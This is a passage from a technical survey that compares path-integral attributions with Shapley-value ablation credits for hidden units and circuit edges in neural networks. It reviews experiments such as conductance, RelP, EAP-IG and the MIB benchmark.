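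Zero also works as a baseline if we ablate only part of what enters the normalization, such as the heads of one layer, because the rest of the running total usually keeps the denominator well above zero. If we add a fixed 1 to $h_1^2 + h_2^2$ to represent the rest, the path credits from zero are 0.69 and $-0.12$, and the Shapley credits are 0.64 and $-0.06$. A mean activation can also fail as a baseline, because activations that point in many directions can average to something close to zero. A baseline with a large norm fails if it points exactly opposite to the actual state, as $(-1, -1)$ does, because the line between them passes through the origin.

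Normalization may not be an important source of error when the baseline is another prompt. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compared one-gradient estimates with patching on Mary-and-John prompts, both in GPT-2 small and in a version without LayerNorm. Removing LayerNorm did not improve the estimates, contrary to expectations. *Attribution Patching* reports that such estimates are decent for head outputs but bad for the whole residual stream, so the size of the change may matter more than normalization. Neither result tests path integrals against Shapley values, but together they suggest that the explosion from a zero baseline is a poor guide to what happens between two similar prompts.

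### Jumps in the output

The ordinary path formula omits jumps. For the hard gate with $\theta = 0.25$, it gives $h_1$ zero credit and $h_2$ a credit of 0.75, leaving 0.25 of the output unassigned. The same problem occurs in networks with discrete switches, such as those that select which expert modules process each word.

In *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) extend the path credit to functions with jumps. They worked on lending, where a single score may combine neural networks with decision trees, whose output is constant between jumps. Their method finds every point where the straight line crosses a boundary and integrates slopes between those points as usual. At a crossing, it assigns the whole jump to the variable whose threshold the line has crossed. If the line crosses several thresholds at the same point, it computes a Shapley value from the function's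 values in the small regions that meet there.

For the hard gate, this gives $h_1$ the missing 0.25 and makes the credits $\theta$ and $1 - \theta$ again. The extension uses Shapley values at the jumps, and Feng and colleagues dismiss it as not particularly novel for that reason. A Shapley value for a tiny neighbourhood of the crossing is a different quantity from one for the whole range. Suppose the output is 1 when $h_1 \ge 0.4$ and $h_2 \ge 0.6$, and 0 otherwise. Along the line to $(1, 1)$, the output stays at 0 when $h_1$ reaches 0.4 and jumps to 1 when $h_2$ reaches 0.6, so $h_2$ gets all the credit, whereas ablation gives each unit $\tfrac12$.

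Ward and colleagues state that the extended method recovers the correct Shapley values for on–off games modelled by decision trees. The example shows that this depends on where the tree's thresholds are. The claim is true if every threshold is the same fraction of the way from the baseline to the actual value, for example when a tree splits all its yes-or-no variables at one half.

Merrill and colleagues prove that their rule is the only one that satisfies an enlarged list of axioms. One of these axioms, insensitivity to remote change, requires credits to depend only on how the function behaves near the path. This excludes Shapley credits, which depend on corners of the box far from the path, so the theorem cannot help anyone choose between the two rules.

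Hidden units are a further difficulty because the proof covers only boundaries perpendicular to an axis. A neuron's threshold applies to a weighted sum, so its boundary is usually slanted. Let the output be 1 when $2h_1 + h_2 \ge 1.5$, with both activations at 1. If we replace the jump with a steep ramp that has the same slant, the path credits are $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac13$. If we instead replace the slanted boundary with a very fine staircase, the path crosses either a vertical or a horizontal face, and one unit gets all the credit. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that different approximations to a jump can give different credits. The ablation game needs no approximation, and its Shapley credits are 1 and 0 because $h_1$ alone reaches the threshold and $h_2$ alone does not.

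### Scaled states and mixed states

People usually argue for one credit over the other by saying that the other relies on states that never occur in the network. Sundararajan and Najmi argue this way for the path method. With a black image as the baseline, the straight-line path passes through darker versions of the picture, whereas Shapley's formula needs pictures in which some pixels are black and others are not. Ward and colleagues argue for Shapley's formula in games with indivisible players, where adding half a player to a team makes no sense.

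*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives theoretical support for the complaint about mixtures. Suppose activations fill a disc of radius $r$, and take one state at the right-hand edge and another at the top. Combining the first coordinate of the right-hand state with the second coordinate of the top one gives a point at distance $\sqrt2\,r$ from the centre, outside the disc. A straight line between any two points of the disc stays inside it. Grant, Han and colleagues prove that patching coordinates will eventually leave the natural region for almost any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes.

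But real activations do not fill a disc, because normalization keeps them close to the surface of a sphere. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) note this in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, and suggest that most straight lines between activations also stay close to the surface. For two perpendicular activations of equal length, the midpoint is 29 per cent shorter than either. Taking half the coordinates from each usually preserves the length better, provided the coordinates are of similar size. By this measure the mixture is more natural than the midpoint, although there may still be no prompt that produces its direction.

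Janiak and colleagues also measured how the output changes along the line. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, they replaced the running total after the first layer with blends of its values on two prompts, at 50 points. For dissimilar prompts the output stayed almost constant near each end and changed sharply in between, whereas for similar prompts it changed at a nearly even rate. The jump became sharper with training and model size. A path credit for two dissimilar prompts therefore depends mainly on the slopes in a short stretch of artificial states. If that stretch covers 5 per cent of the path, ten evenly spaced samples have only a 50 per cent chance of hitting it.

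An unnatural state is not necessarily misleading. Grant and colleagues call a departure from the model's normal states harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates pathways that the model does not normally use. They stress that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being made. *How to Think About Activation Patching* warns that, in practice, an ablation may destroy performance because it isolated the right circuit, or merely because it put the model in a state that never normally occurs. The second possibility undermines claims about how the model normally works, but not claims about what ablation does.

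Natural-looking states don't guarantee sensible credits either. In the normalization example, nearly every state on the path from zero has the same effect on the next layer as the actual state, but the path credits are still absurd.

The path credit is most convincing when activations vary by degree and the baseline is another realistic state. In the jump example, $h_2$ has a Shapley credit of 0 because $h_1$ at full strength crosses the threshold alone. If $h_1$ were 0.6, as it might be on another input, both units would be needed to cross it. The path credit of $\tfrac13$ reflects that dependence, which the Shapley credit misses because it only considers each unit fully on or off. The Shapley credit is most convincing for backups and for any unit that researchers intend to remove whole. In all of these cases, it is the better choice for predicting or summarising ablations, and the path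 credit is an approximation whose error depends on the operation.

| Output | Baseline → actual state | Path credits | Shapley credits | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(0, 2h_1 + h_2 - 1)$ | (0, 0) → (1, 1) | 4/3, 2/3 | 3/2, 1/2 | Only $h_1$ can cross the threshold alone |
| $\max(h_1, h_2)$ | (0, 0) → (1, 0.9) | 1, 0 | 0.55, 0.45 | The backup never leads on the path |
| $h_2$ if $h_1$ passes $\theta$, else 0 | (0, 0) → (1, 1) | $\theta$, $1 - \theta$ | 1/2, 1/2 | Ablation is blind to where the gate opens |
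| $v\,\sigma(s)$, credits to $s$, $v$ | $s$: −2 → 6, $v$: 0 → 1 | 0.26, 0.73 | 0.44, 0.56 | The gate opens early on the path |
| $h_1/\sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2 + 10^{-5}}$ | (0, 0) → (1, 1) | 2.76, −2.05 | 0.85, −0.15 | Scaling cancels in the output but not in the credits |
| The same | (0, 2) → (1, 1) | 0.52, 0.19 | 0.58, 0.13 | The interaction varies, but the norm stays large |
| 1 if $2h_1 + h_2 \ge 1.5$, else 0 | (0, 0) → (1, 1) | 2/3, 1/3 (steep ramp) | 1, 0 | $h_2$ matters only when $h_1$ is partly on |

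## Ablation experiments on hidden units

In trained networks, researchers have mostly compared the two kinds of credit indirectly, by scoring a network's units, ablating some of them and checking how well the scores predict the change in output. The Shapley value averages a unit's effect as the fraction $t$ of other units left on ranges from 0 to 1, but each ablation test covers only part of that range. Ablating one unit in an intact network corresponds to $t = 1$. Ablating a random 5 per cent of units corresponds to $t = 0.95$, and keeping a small group while ablating everything else comes close to $t = 0$. A cruder score could therefore do better than exact Shapley values on one of these tests.

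### One filter at a time

Dhamdhere and colleagues ran the first such test of conductance in 2018, on 100 ImageNet photographs and an Inception network with 5,484 filters. For each photograph, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance and ablated each one in turn, setting its bias to minus infinity so that it output zero. They correlated the conductances with the resulting drops in the predicted label's score, then repeated the process for three other measures. A second experiment used 100 sentences and a 256-filter text classifier that judges whether a review is positive or negative.

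| Measure | Correlation, Inception | Correlation, text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Final slope times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation alone | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Activation alone does badly because it is never negative for these filters, even though many of them lower the output. In the text classifier, almost every filter consistently supported either positive or negative sentiment. Internal influence has the wrong sign there because it leaves out the input values, and the word embedding values are mostly negative.

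Dhamdhere and colleagues regard the first row as an artefact of the test. Ablating one filter while the others keep their actual values coarsely measures the slope in that filter, which favours scores based on the slope. Slope times activation has a further advantage because it measures from zero, the value to which the ablation sets the filter. Conductance measures from the filter's activation on a baseline image, which need not be zero.

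A small example shows how misleading the test can be. Take four units with activations of 1, a baseline of zero and the output

$$G = \min(h_1 + h_2, 1) + 0.3\,h_3 + 0.6\,h_4 .$$

| Score | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | Correlation with single ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the unit alone | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Final slope times activation | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
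| Shapley value (and path credit) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.21 |

The exact Shapley values have a correlation of only 0.21, because they give credit to the redundant pair. The lower correlation of conductance in the real networks is therefore not evidence that conductance is further from the Shapley value than slope times activation is, and the correlation of 0.79 is not evidence that conductance is close to it. The Inception test also covered only ten filters per image, apparently a different ten for each measure, so it could not reveal important filters that a measure had ranked low.

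Dhamdhere and colleagues also removed filters cumulatively, in order of conductance, until the prediction changed. This took 3.7 filters on average. Only three of the 100 images needed more than ten, and the maximum was 16. When they instead removed the ten filters with the highest internal influence, the prediction changed for only five images. Removing several filters together can expose redundancy that single ablation misses, so this is better evidence that conductance finds filters that matter to the prediction. However, they gave no corresponding figure for slope times activation, the stronger competitor.

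In their last experiment, they tested filters by classification instead of ablation. They chose four sets of five ImageNet labels, such as five breeds of dog, and scored every filter on about 30 training images per label. They then trained a simple linear classifier on the activations of the few highest-scoring filters and tested it on about 20 other images per label. The table gives its percentage accuracy over all four sets.

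| Filters chosen by | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| Final slope times activation | 56.9 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Internal influence | 48.5 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Activation alone | 46.5 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 60.5 |

Conductance comes first at every size, with its largest lead at five filters. But this experiment measures how much information the filters carry about the label, not how much the network relies on them. A filter can carry information that later layers don't use, and the new classifier would still benefit from it.

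### Ablating many units together

Shrikumar and colleagues also tried DeepLIFT and a single gradient in the digit-network test mentioned earlier, which ablates a tenth of a layer at once. The baseline was a black image, and the output was the top digit's logit minus the average logit of all ten digits. The table gives the average error in that output.

| Method | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
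| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule throughout | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| One slope times change in activation | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |

Ten steps along the path did no better than a single gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from this tie, since a single gradient fails when the output has saturated. The network's structure is a likely explanation for the tie. If a network of $\max(0, z)$ neurons has no biases, doubling the brightness of the image doubles every activation and keeps the same neurons on. The slopes are then the same at every point between black and the actual image, so one gradient gives the whole integral exactly. Small biases would change this only slightly. The tie may therefore reflect the black baseline and simple network more than any general weakness of path credit.

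Even exact Shapley values would leave some error on this test. If units interact only in pairs, ablating a group removes all the interactions between its members and the rest of the layer, but the Shapley value assigns only half of each such interaction to the group, and the other half is the error. Methods can still differ in how much error they leave, since DeepLIFT's default rules reduced the error in the second layer by 43 per cent.

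In fully connected layers, those default rules apply RevealCancel, which separates the inputs that push a neuron up from those that push it down. It then averages the effect of adding each group first and adding it second, which gives the group's Shapley value in a two-player game. For a neuron $\max(0, z)$ with inputs of $+3$ and $-2$, the output is 1. RevealCancel gives the two inputs credits of $2$ and $-1$, whereas integrated gradients gives $3$ and $-2$. Since the Rescale rule alone did no better than conductance, RevealCancel must account for the improvement. This suggests that on–off credit predicts group ablation better, but DeepLIFT applies the rule neuron by neuron, so its scores are not Shapley values of the whole layer.

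Ablating random groups gives a test closer to the Shapley game, because the results do not depend on a researcher's choice of group. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, used three image classifiers with between 2,306 and 82,944 components. A component was a filter in the two convolutional networks and a row of a weight matrix in the vision transformer. They set the weights of a random 5 or 10 per cent of components to zero and measured the margin between the right label and the highest-scoring wrong label. For each image, they correlated these margins with the margins predicted by summing the components' scores.

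When 5 per cent of a ResNet-50's 22,720 filters were ablated, single-ablation scores had a correlation of 0.34. Shah and colleagues report that conductance and internal influence had low correlations in all three networks. Their own method, COAR, reached 0.65 by fitting a linear regression to 100,000 random ablations. Each coefficient estimates a filter's average effect when about 95 per cent of the others are on, which is the slope of Owen's multilinear extension near $t = 0.95$. COAR learns from the same kind of ablation that the test uses, so its lead over the other methods is unsurprising.

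The result for conductance is more concerning than its second place on single ablation, because each prediction here sums the scores of more than 1,000 filters, so a method needs accurate scores for ordinary filters as well as the top ten. Single ablation still has some advantage, since a network with 95 per cent of its filters is close to intact. The baselines also differ again, because zeroing a filter's weights does not put it in the state it has on a baseline image. The experiment shows that conductance predicts this kind of ablation poorly, but does not separate the effect of the path from that of the baseline.

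### Sampled Shapley values against conductance

Ghorbani and Zou ranked the same filters by conductance and by sampled Shapley value, then removed the top filters in each ranking and measured the effect. This appears to be the only published comparison of this kind. In Inception-v3, removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered ImageNet accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing twenty lowered it to 8 per cent. Removing twenty random filters had no effect.

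They also used both scores to repair models. In one case, they repaired the biased face model and tested it on faces balanced by race and gender. In another, they removed the filters that an attacker exploited most when slightly altering images to force a wrong label.

| Result | Shapley value | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed before accuracy fell to chance | 30 | about 60 |
| Accuracy on "carousel" after removing 10 filters | 20% | 64% |
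| Accuracy on "carousel" after removing 20 filters | 8% | 40% |
| Accuracy on balanced faces after repair (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Filters removed to block the attack | 16 | 20 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images after blocking it (74% before) | 67% | 53.2% |

The Shapley value does better in every comparison, but the comparisons favour it because its game used the same measure as the test, such as accuracy with filters fixed at their mean outputs. Conductance divides up a label's score on individual images, relative to a baseline image. A filter can raise that score on most images without changing which label comes first, and so without affecting accuracy. The overall conductances also came from 100 images, while the Shapley calculation drew batches from 25,000. In the carousel experiment both methods used 25 images, so the amount of data cannot explain the gap there. When ten filters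 were removed, the network still recognised 16 of another 25 images under one ranking and five under the other.

The Shapley values and conductance also depend on different states of the network. Accuracy in Inception-v3 collapses once about 10 per cent of its filters are off. If we switch filters on in a random order, almost all the gain in accuracy comes from the last tenth, so these Shapley values depend almost entirely on values of $t$ between 0.9 and 1. Conductance averages over the whole range from the baseline image to the actual one, and a network may recognise a half-dark photograph quite well. The two scores can therefore disagree even when no single neuron has an unusual nonlinearity.

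Ghorbani and Zou do not report a correlation or the overlap between the two lists of top filters, so their results do not show how closely the credits agree. Sampling error is unlikely to be the main problem, since in a smaller face network their fast estimates explained 97.5 per cent of the variance in the values from much longer sampling. No published study seems to report how closely sampled ablation Shapley values agree with either conductance or activation-space IG on the same hidden units. Stiller and colleagues measured correlations mostly above 0.9, but for network inputs, not hidden units.

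Such a study would be feasible in a small network. For the text classifier with 256 filters, 1,000 random orders would take 256,000 forward passes per sentence. Both methods would need to use the same output and baseline activations, which no experiment so far has ensured.

The comparison also overstates how much computation conductance needs. Ghorbani and Zou report 21 hours for the Shapley values and 19 hours for conductance, on 100 machines. The Shapley values took about 45 million forward passes, and conductance took about 46 million gradient calculations because they computed it separately for each filter. The formula of Shrikumar and colleagues can score every filter with 5,000 gradient calculations, using 100 images and 50 steps per image, which is about 9,000 times fewer.

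### Selecting critical pathways

Path credit can also identify the part of a network that handles a particular input. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) looked for a small set of neurons that carries the information behind one prediction. Earlier work had looked for the smallest set that preserves the output when all other neurons are turned off, but Khakzar et al. showed that this can select the wrong neurons. Removing some active neurons can activate others that were silent on the original input, and the pruned network may then reach the same answer by a route that the intact network did not use.

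To demonstrate this, they designed a pruning procedure to find such routes in VGG-16, an image network. It kept 10 per cent of the neurons, about 69 per cent of which had originally been silent. An existing pruning method kept about 8 per cent of such neurons even with its most favourable starting point. With a baseline of zero, a silent neuron's actual and baseline activations are equal, so the Shapley value and path credit both give it no credit. Ranking neurons by either score therefore avoids the problem.

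Khakzar and colleagues scored neurons in two ways: by activation-space IG from zero with 50 steps, and by the absolute value of a single gradient times the activation. They selected the top neurons, held all others constant, and used the gradient of the remaining network to mark the important pixels. They tested these maps by removing pixels, in one case retraining the network on the altered images. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better.

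| Test and images | Path credit for neurons | One slope for neurons | Integrated gradients for pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least important pixels removed, CIFAR-10 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| Least important pixels removed, Birdsnap | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Least important pixels removed, ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.041 |
| Top pixels removed and network retrained, CIFAR-10 | 0.574 | 0.580 | 0.741 |
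| Top pixels removed and network retrained, Birdsnap | 0.099 | 0.117 | 0.242 |

Scoring neurons first worked much better than scoring pixels directly, but integrating slopes along the path worked little better than using a single slope. The argument about the lack of biases in the digit network would also explain much of this small difference. With a baseline of zero, the slopes of a $\max(0, z)$ network change along the path only because of biases in later layers. The integrated and single-slope scores chose increasingly similar neurons towards the end of the network, as we would expect if the slopes change less when fewer biases follow.

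Khakzar and colleagues describe the path score as an approximation to the Shapley value, but they did not compare it with sampled Shapley values. They tested it by removing pixels, not neurons, so their results give no direct evidence about ablation credit. The results do show that 50 gradients may be hardly better than one for finding important neurons in such networks.

### RelP and its frozen nonlinearities

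Recent work on language models raises a similar doubt about the value of integrating. Arora and colleagues compared activation-space IG with RelP, which multiplies a neuron's change in activation by a single gradient. RelP takes this gradient from a simplified copy of the network that gives the same output on the prompt but treats parts of the calculation as constants when computing gradients.

RelP holds constant the divisor in normalization, the attention weights and part of the activation function. In Llama models the activation function is $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, and RelP holds $\sigma(z)$ constant.

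For an activation function on its own, freezing agrees with path credit from zero. If $z$ is a weighted sum of units that all start at zero, the proportional rule gives unit $i$ a credit of $w_i h_i \cdot z\sigma(z)/z = w_i h_i\,\sigma(z)$, which is RelP's score. For attention and normalization, freezing generally agrees with neither kind of credit, for the same reasons as LibraGrad, which freezes the same parts.

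RelP's half rule halves the gradient at each multiplication. Each neuron in a Llama feed-forward block multiplies a gate by a value, so its activation is $a = s\,\sigma(s)\,u$, where $s$ controls the gate and $u$ is the value. With $\sigma(s)$ frozen at a constant $c$, this becomes $a = c\,s\,u$. Slope times activation then gives $c\,s\,u$ to each of $s$ and $u$, for a total of $2a$. Without the half rule, the total credit would double each time a path went through such a block.

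Arora and colleagues use the adding-up property to justify the factor of one half. That property alone would also allow a split of one third and two thirds, but both credit rules give an equal split. With a baseline of zero, $c\,s\,u$ is a product like $h_1 h_2$, so each part's path credit and Shapley credit are both $\tfrac12\,c\,s\,u$.

If we no longer freeze $\sigma(s)$, the Shapley credits are still one half each, because the product is zero unless both parts are on. The path credits change because the gate opens gradually. With $s = 2$, the gate gets 56 per cent and the value 44 per cent. So for a single gated neuron measured from zero, the half rule matches the Shapley value exactly but path credit only approximately.

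With any other baseline, the half rule is no longer exact. Suppose $s$ rises from 2 to 3 and $u$ from 4 to 5, with $c = 1$, so the product rises by 7, from 8 to 15. Both credit rules multiply each part's change by the average of the other part's two values, which gives 4.5 to $s$ and 2.5 to $u$. The half rule instead multiplies each change by half of the other part's final value, which gives 2.5 and 1.5, a total of only 4.

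### RelP in Llama 3.1 8B

In their main experiment, Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from 2024, needs to match a verb to its subject. The prompts came in pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", which should be followed by "are" and "is". They scored the neurons inside the feed-forward blocks on 300 pairs for each of four sentence patterns. They then kept the neurons with the highest scores, fixed all others at their mean activations and tested the model on 40 new pairs. Besides faithfulness, they measured how much of the behaviour remained when they ablated the selected neurons instead, which should be little if the selection is good.

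RelP did better than activation-space IG in almost all settings, using one backward pass where IG used ten. It came close to perfect results on both measures with about 200 neurons, although the model has about 459,000 such neurons at every word position. The attention heads kept running normally, so the 200 neurons do not perform the whole task alone. RelP had only a slight advantage with features that sparse autoencoders had found in the blocks' outputs, and none with those from the running total.

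RelP also did best when the researchers had no paired prompts and used zero as the baseline for every neuron. The half rule is exact for a gated neuron in that setting but not with paired prompts, so exactly matching the Shapley value cannot fully explain RelP's success. A steadier gradient may also help, since ten steps may be too few to integrate accurately through such a deep model.

The scores used the other prompt or zero as the baseline, while the test fixed ablated neurons at their means, so neither score measured credit in the game that the test used. The test also kept a small group of neurons and ablated nearly all the others, so it gives little information about a neuron's effect when most others are on. A ranking that finds a compact working set should place one good neuron from a redundant pair near the top and can leave out the other, whereas the Shapley value may give both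 the same credit. So RelP's better selections are no evidence that its scores are closer to ablation Shapley values.

Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on the MIB benchmark, which measures how far the behaviour of circuits of different sizes departs from the full model's. They did not include conductance in the comparison. The averages below cover five tasks in Llama 3.1, and lower is better.

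| What the method scores | Method | Average departure |
|---|---|---|
| Whole heads and blocks | One gradient | 0.45 |
| Whole heads and blocks | Gradients averaged along a path | 0.41 |
| Edges | One gradient (EAP) | 0.08 |
| Edges | RelP | 0.08 |
| Edges | EAP-IG on inputs | 0.10 |
| Edges | Interpolated activations | 0.16 |
| Random choice | None | 0.74 |

Averaging along a path helped slightly for whole components but not for edges. RelP tied with plain EAP on average and beat every other method on only one task, a set of difficult science questions. Arora and colleagues reported only the best-performing variant of RelP, which may overstate its performance.

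## Tests of edge scores in language models

MIB evaluates edge scores by how well the resulting circuits work. Researchers have also used two other standards, and none of the three is the ablation Shapley value.

- Agreement with single-edge patching: researchers compare the scores with the effects of patching each edge alone. Such an effect is the edge's contribution in the last position of an order, whereas the Shapley value averages over every position.
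- Faithfulness of the circuit that the highest-scoring edges form: this depends on the value of one set of edges, whereas a Shapley value compares many sets with and without an edge.
- Recovery of a known circuit: they check whether the edges of a circuit known in advance score higher than the others. An edge that never matters has a Shapley value of zero, so exact Shapley values should do well here. But so would any other scores that separate the two groups.

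Exact Shapley values can do badly on the faithfulness test. In the earlier linear graph, the direct edge carries a change of 1 and has a Shapley value of 1, while the path through $H$ carries 1.5 and each of its two edges has a Shapley value of 0.75. The top two edges by Shapley value are therefore the direct edge and one edge of the path, which has no effect without the other, so the circuit's faithfulness is $1/2.5 = 0.4$. Single-edge patching ranks the two path edges first, and their circuit has a faithfulness of 0.6. If the circuit can have only one edge, faithfulness is 0.4 with the Shapley ranking and 0 with single-edge patching.

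### EAP against single-edge patching

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with patching on a small model that completes docstrings, the comments that document Python functions. Agreement was weak, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that EAP overestimates the effect of patching about twofold.

The slope is weak evidence that EAP overestimates effects in general, because its scores were noisy rather than uniformly too large. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two sets' spreads. The correlation here is $\sqrt{0.27} \approx 0.52$, which is close to the slope, so the two sets of scores must have almost the same spread. If EAP had doubled every effect, its scores would have had twice the spread and a perfect correlation.

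However, Syed and colleagues found a systematic overestimate for the outliers. They gradually moved one edge's activation from its clean value to its corrupted value and plotted the metric along the way. The curve was concave, so extrapolating from the slope at the clean end overestimated the total change.

Despite its noisy scores, EAP was good at recovering circuits already worked out by hand. Syed and colleagues compared it with ACDC, the search method from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC goes through the graph and removes an edge if patching it, on top of the edges already removed, barely changes the output. EAP separated circuit edges from other edges better than ACDC on two of the three tasks and worse on the third. In the Mary-and-John task, only six edges outside the known circuit had EAP scores beyond $\pm 0.25$. On the docstring task,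 running ACDC on the edges EAP kept improved the results further.

Recovering a circuit only requires ranking the right edges near the top, which an inaccurate score can still do. Syed and colleagues also warn that circuits found by people are imperfect, and that comparing against them only works for tasks researchers already understand.

### Six tasks in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues patched all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on six tasks, which allowed them to check both the scores and the circuits. EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with the patching effects on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's errors were smaller than EAP's by only a tiny fraction. Correlation can rise without the error falling because it doesn't depend on the overall scale of the scores.

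EAP-IG was also worse than EAP at reproducing the complete ranking of edges from patching, as measured by Kendall's correlation, which counts every pair of edges equally. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs, and only 2.4 per cent include one of the top 400 edges, so the correlation mostly reflects the order of edges that hardly matter. Among the top 50 or fewer edges, EAP-IG agreed with patching better than EAP did.

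To build each circuit, they started at the output and repeatedly added whichever edge leading into the circuit had the largest absolute score. They usually stopped at 1,000 edges, about 3 per cent of the graph.

| Task | EAP and EAP-IG circuits | Circuits from single-edge patching |
|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John names | Both level off near 0.6 | Soon exceed 0.8 |
| Gendered pronouns | Both exceed 0.8 | Better at up to 500 edges |
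| A later year | EAP-IG ahead by about 0.1 in small circuits | No clear advantage |
| Country of a capital | EAP-IG ahead by at least 0.2 | No clear advantage |
| Verb agreement | EAP completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges | Avoid EAP's failure |
| Category of a word | EAP-IG ahead, by more in larger circuits | Less faithful than the best EAP-IG circuit |

In the names task, patching had this advantage only when the metric was the answer margin, not KL divergence. In the word-category task, with KL divergence and 2,000 edges, EAP-IG reached full faithfulness while EAP reached only half. Hanna and colleagues suggest caution about that result, since a circuit can perform well by leaving out heads that work against the right answer.

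EAP failed on verb agreement partly because it gave too low a score to one edge, the connection from the embeddings to the first feed-forward block. Without that edge, many other components received no clean input. After Hanna and colleagues removed components with no inputs, nothing remained of EAP's circuits with 100 and 200 edges. Yet at around 250 edges, EAP's circuit shared more edges with the patching circuit than EAP-IG's did.

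Recovery of a known circuit can be equally misleading. In the names task, the smallest EAP circuit that contained 90 per cent of the components in the hand-found circuit had a faithfulness of zero. In the year task, the equivalent circuit had a faithfulness of 51 per cent.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the comparison in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B with 100 prompts per task. EAP-IG produced more faithful circuits wherever the two methods differed noticeably. Patching each edge in these larger models took too long, so they did not check the scores themselves against patching results.

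### How exact the integral needs to be

Hanna and colleagues chose five steps based on three of the tasks (names, pronouns and years). With two steps, EAP-IG's circuits for the year task were unfaithful, but using more than three steps brought little improvement on any of the three tasks.

Averaging the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts did almost as well as EAP-IG with five steps, which beat it only on verb agreement. The average also did better than EAP-IG with two steps, though both use two gradients. The two-step method takes its gradients at the midpoint and the clean end, not at the corrupted end. In the faithfulness test, about 97 per cent or more of the edges carry corrupted values, which may explain why gradients from near that end are useful.

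The all-at-once version, which converges to the exact Aumann–Shapley value of the edge game, beat EAP-IG only on names. Its error at the end points may have contributed to the poor result, but computing the integral exactly might not have helped, since even exact credits led to the worse two-edge circuit in the linear graph.

Redundancy is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the exception. The names task has backup heads, and the edge game gives credit to such redundant parts, but single-edge patching misses redundancy and still produced very faithful circuits on that task.

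When choosing a circuit, then, avoiding a single flat gradient matters more than calculating the integral accurately. Current practice reflects this. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), which tests circuits separately on a model's correct answers and its errors, extracts them with five-step EAP-IG. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, recommends EAP-IG as the default and classes the activation-space and two-ended versions as research methods. According to *CircuitKIT*, EAP-GP's adaptive path takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG for the same number of steps.

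### What the MIB scores measure

The most widely used comparison is now the MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues. It builds circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and plots faithfulness $f$ against the share of edges $k$. Two areas summarise the curve:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk .$$

CPR measures how well a circuit performs, so higher is better. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues add the edges with the highest signed scores first. CMD measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, so lower is better. For CMD, they add the edges with the highest absolute scores first.

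CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit that omits edges working against the right answer can outperform the full model. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) criticise CPR for rewarding this. They also object that both areas give a 1 per cent range of circuit sizes the same weight whether the circuits are tiny or contain half the model. They instead use a logarithmic scale for size, which gives more weight to small circuits.

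When the trapezoidal rule is applied to the ten sizes on a linear scale, circuits with at most 5 per cent of the edges receive only 7.4 per cent of the total weight. A method that recovered nothing with up to 1 per cent of the edges, and everything from 2 per cent on, would have a CMD of 0.014. Differences between CMD scores of 0.01 and 0.03 are therefore weak evidence of which method finds the best small circuits. A ranking that recovers nothing until every edge is present still gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, which are exactly the scores of random rankings in GPT-2 small.

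| Task | Model | CMD: EAP | CMD: EAP-IG, inputs | CMD: EAP-IG, activations | CPR: EAP | CPR: EAP-IG, inputs | CPR: EAP-IG, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 1.82 |
| Names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| Names | Gemma-2 2B | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.29 | 3.20 | 2.07 |
| Names | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 2.08 | 1.60 |
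| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.77 |
| Multiple choice | Gemma-2 2B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.57 |
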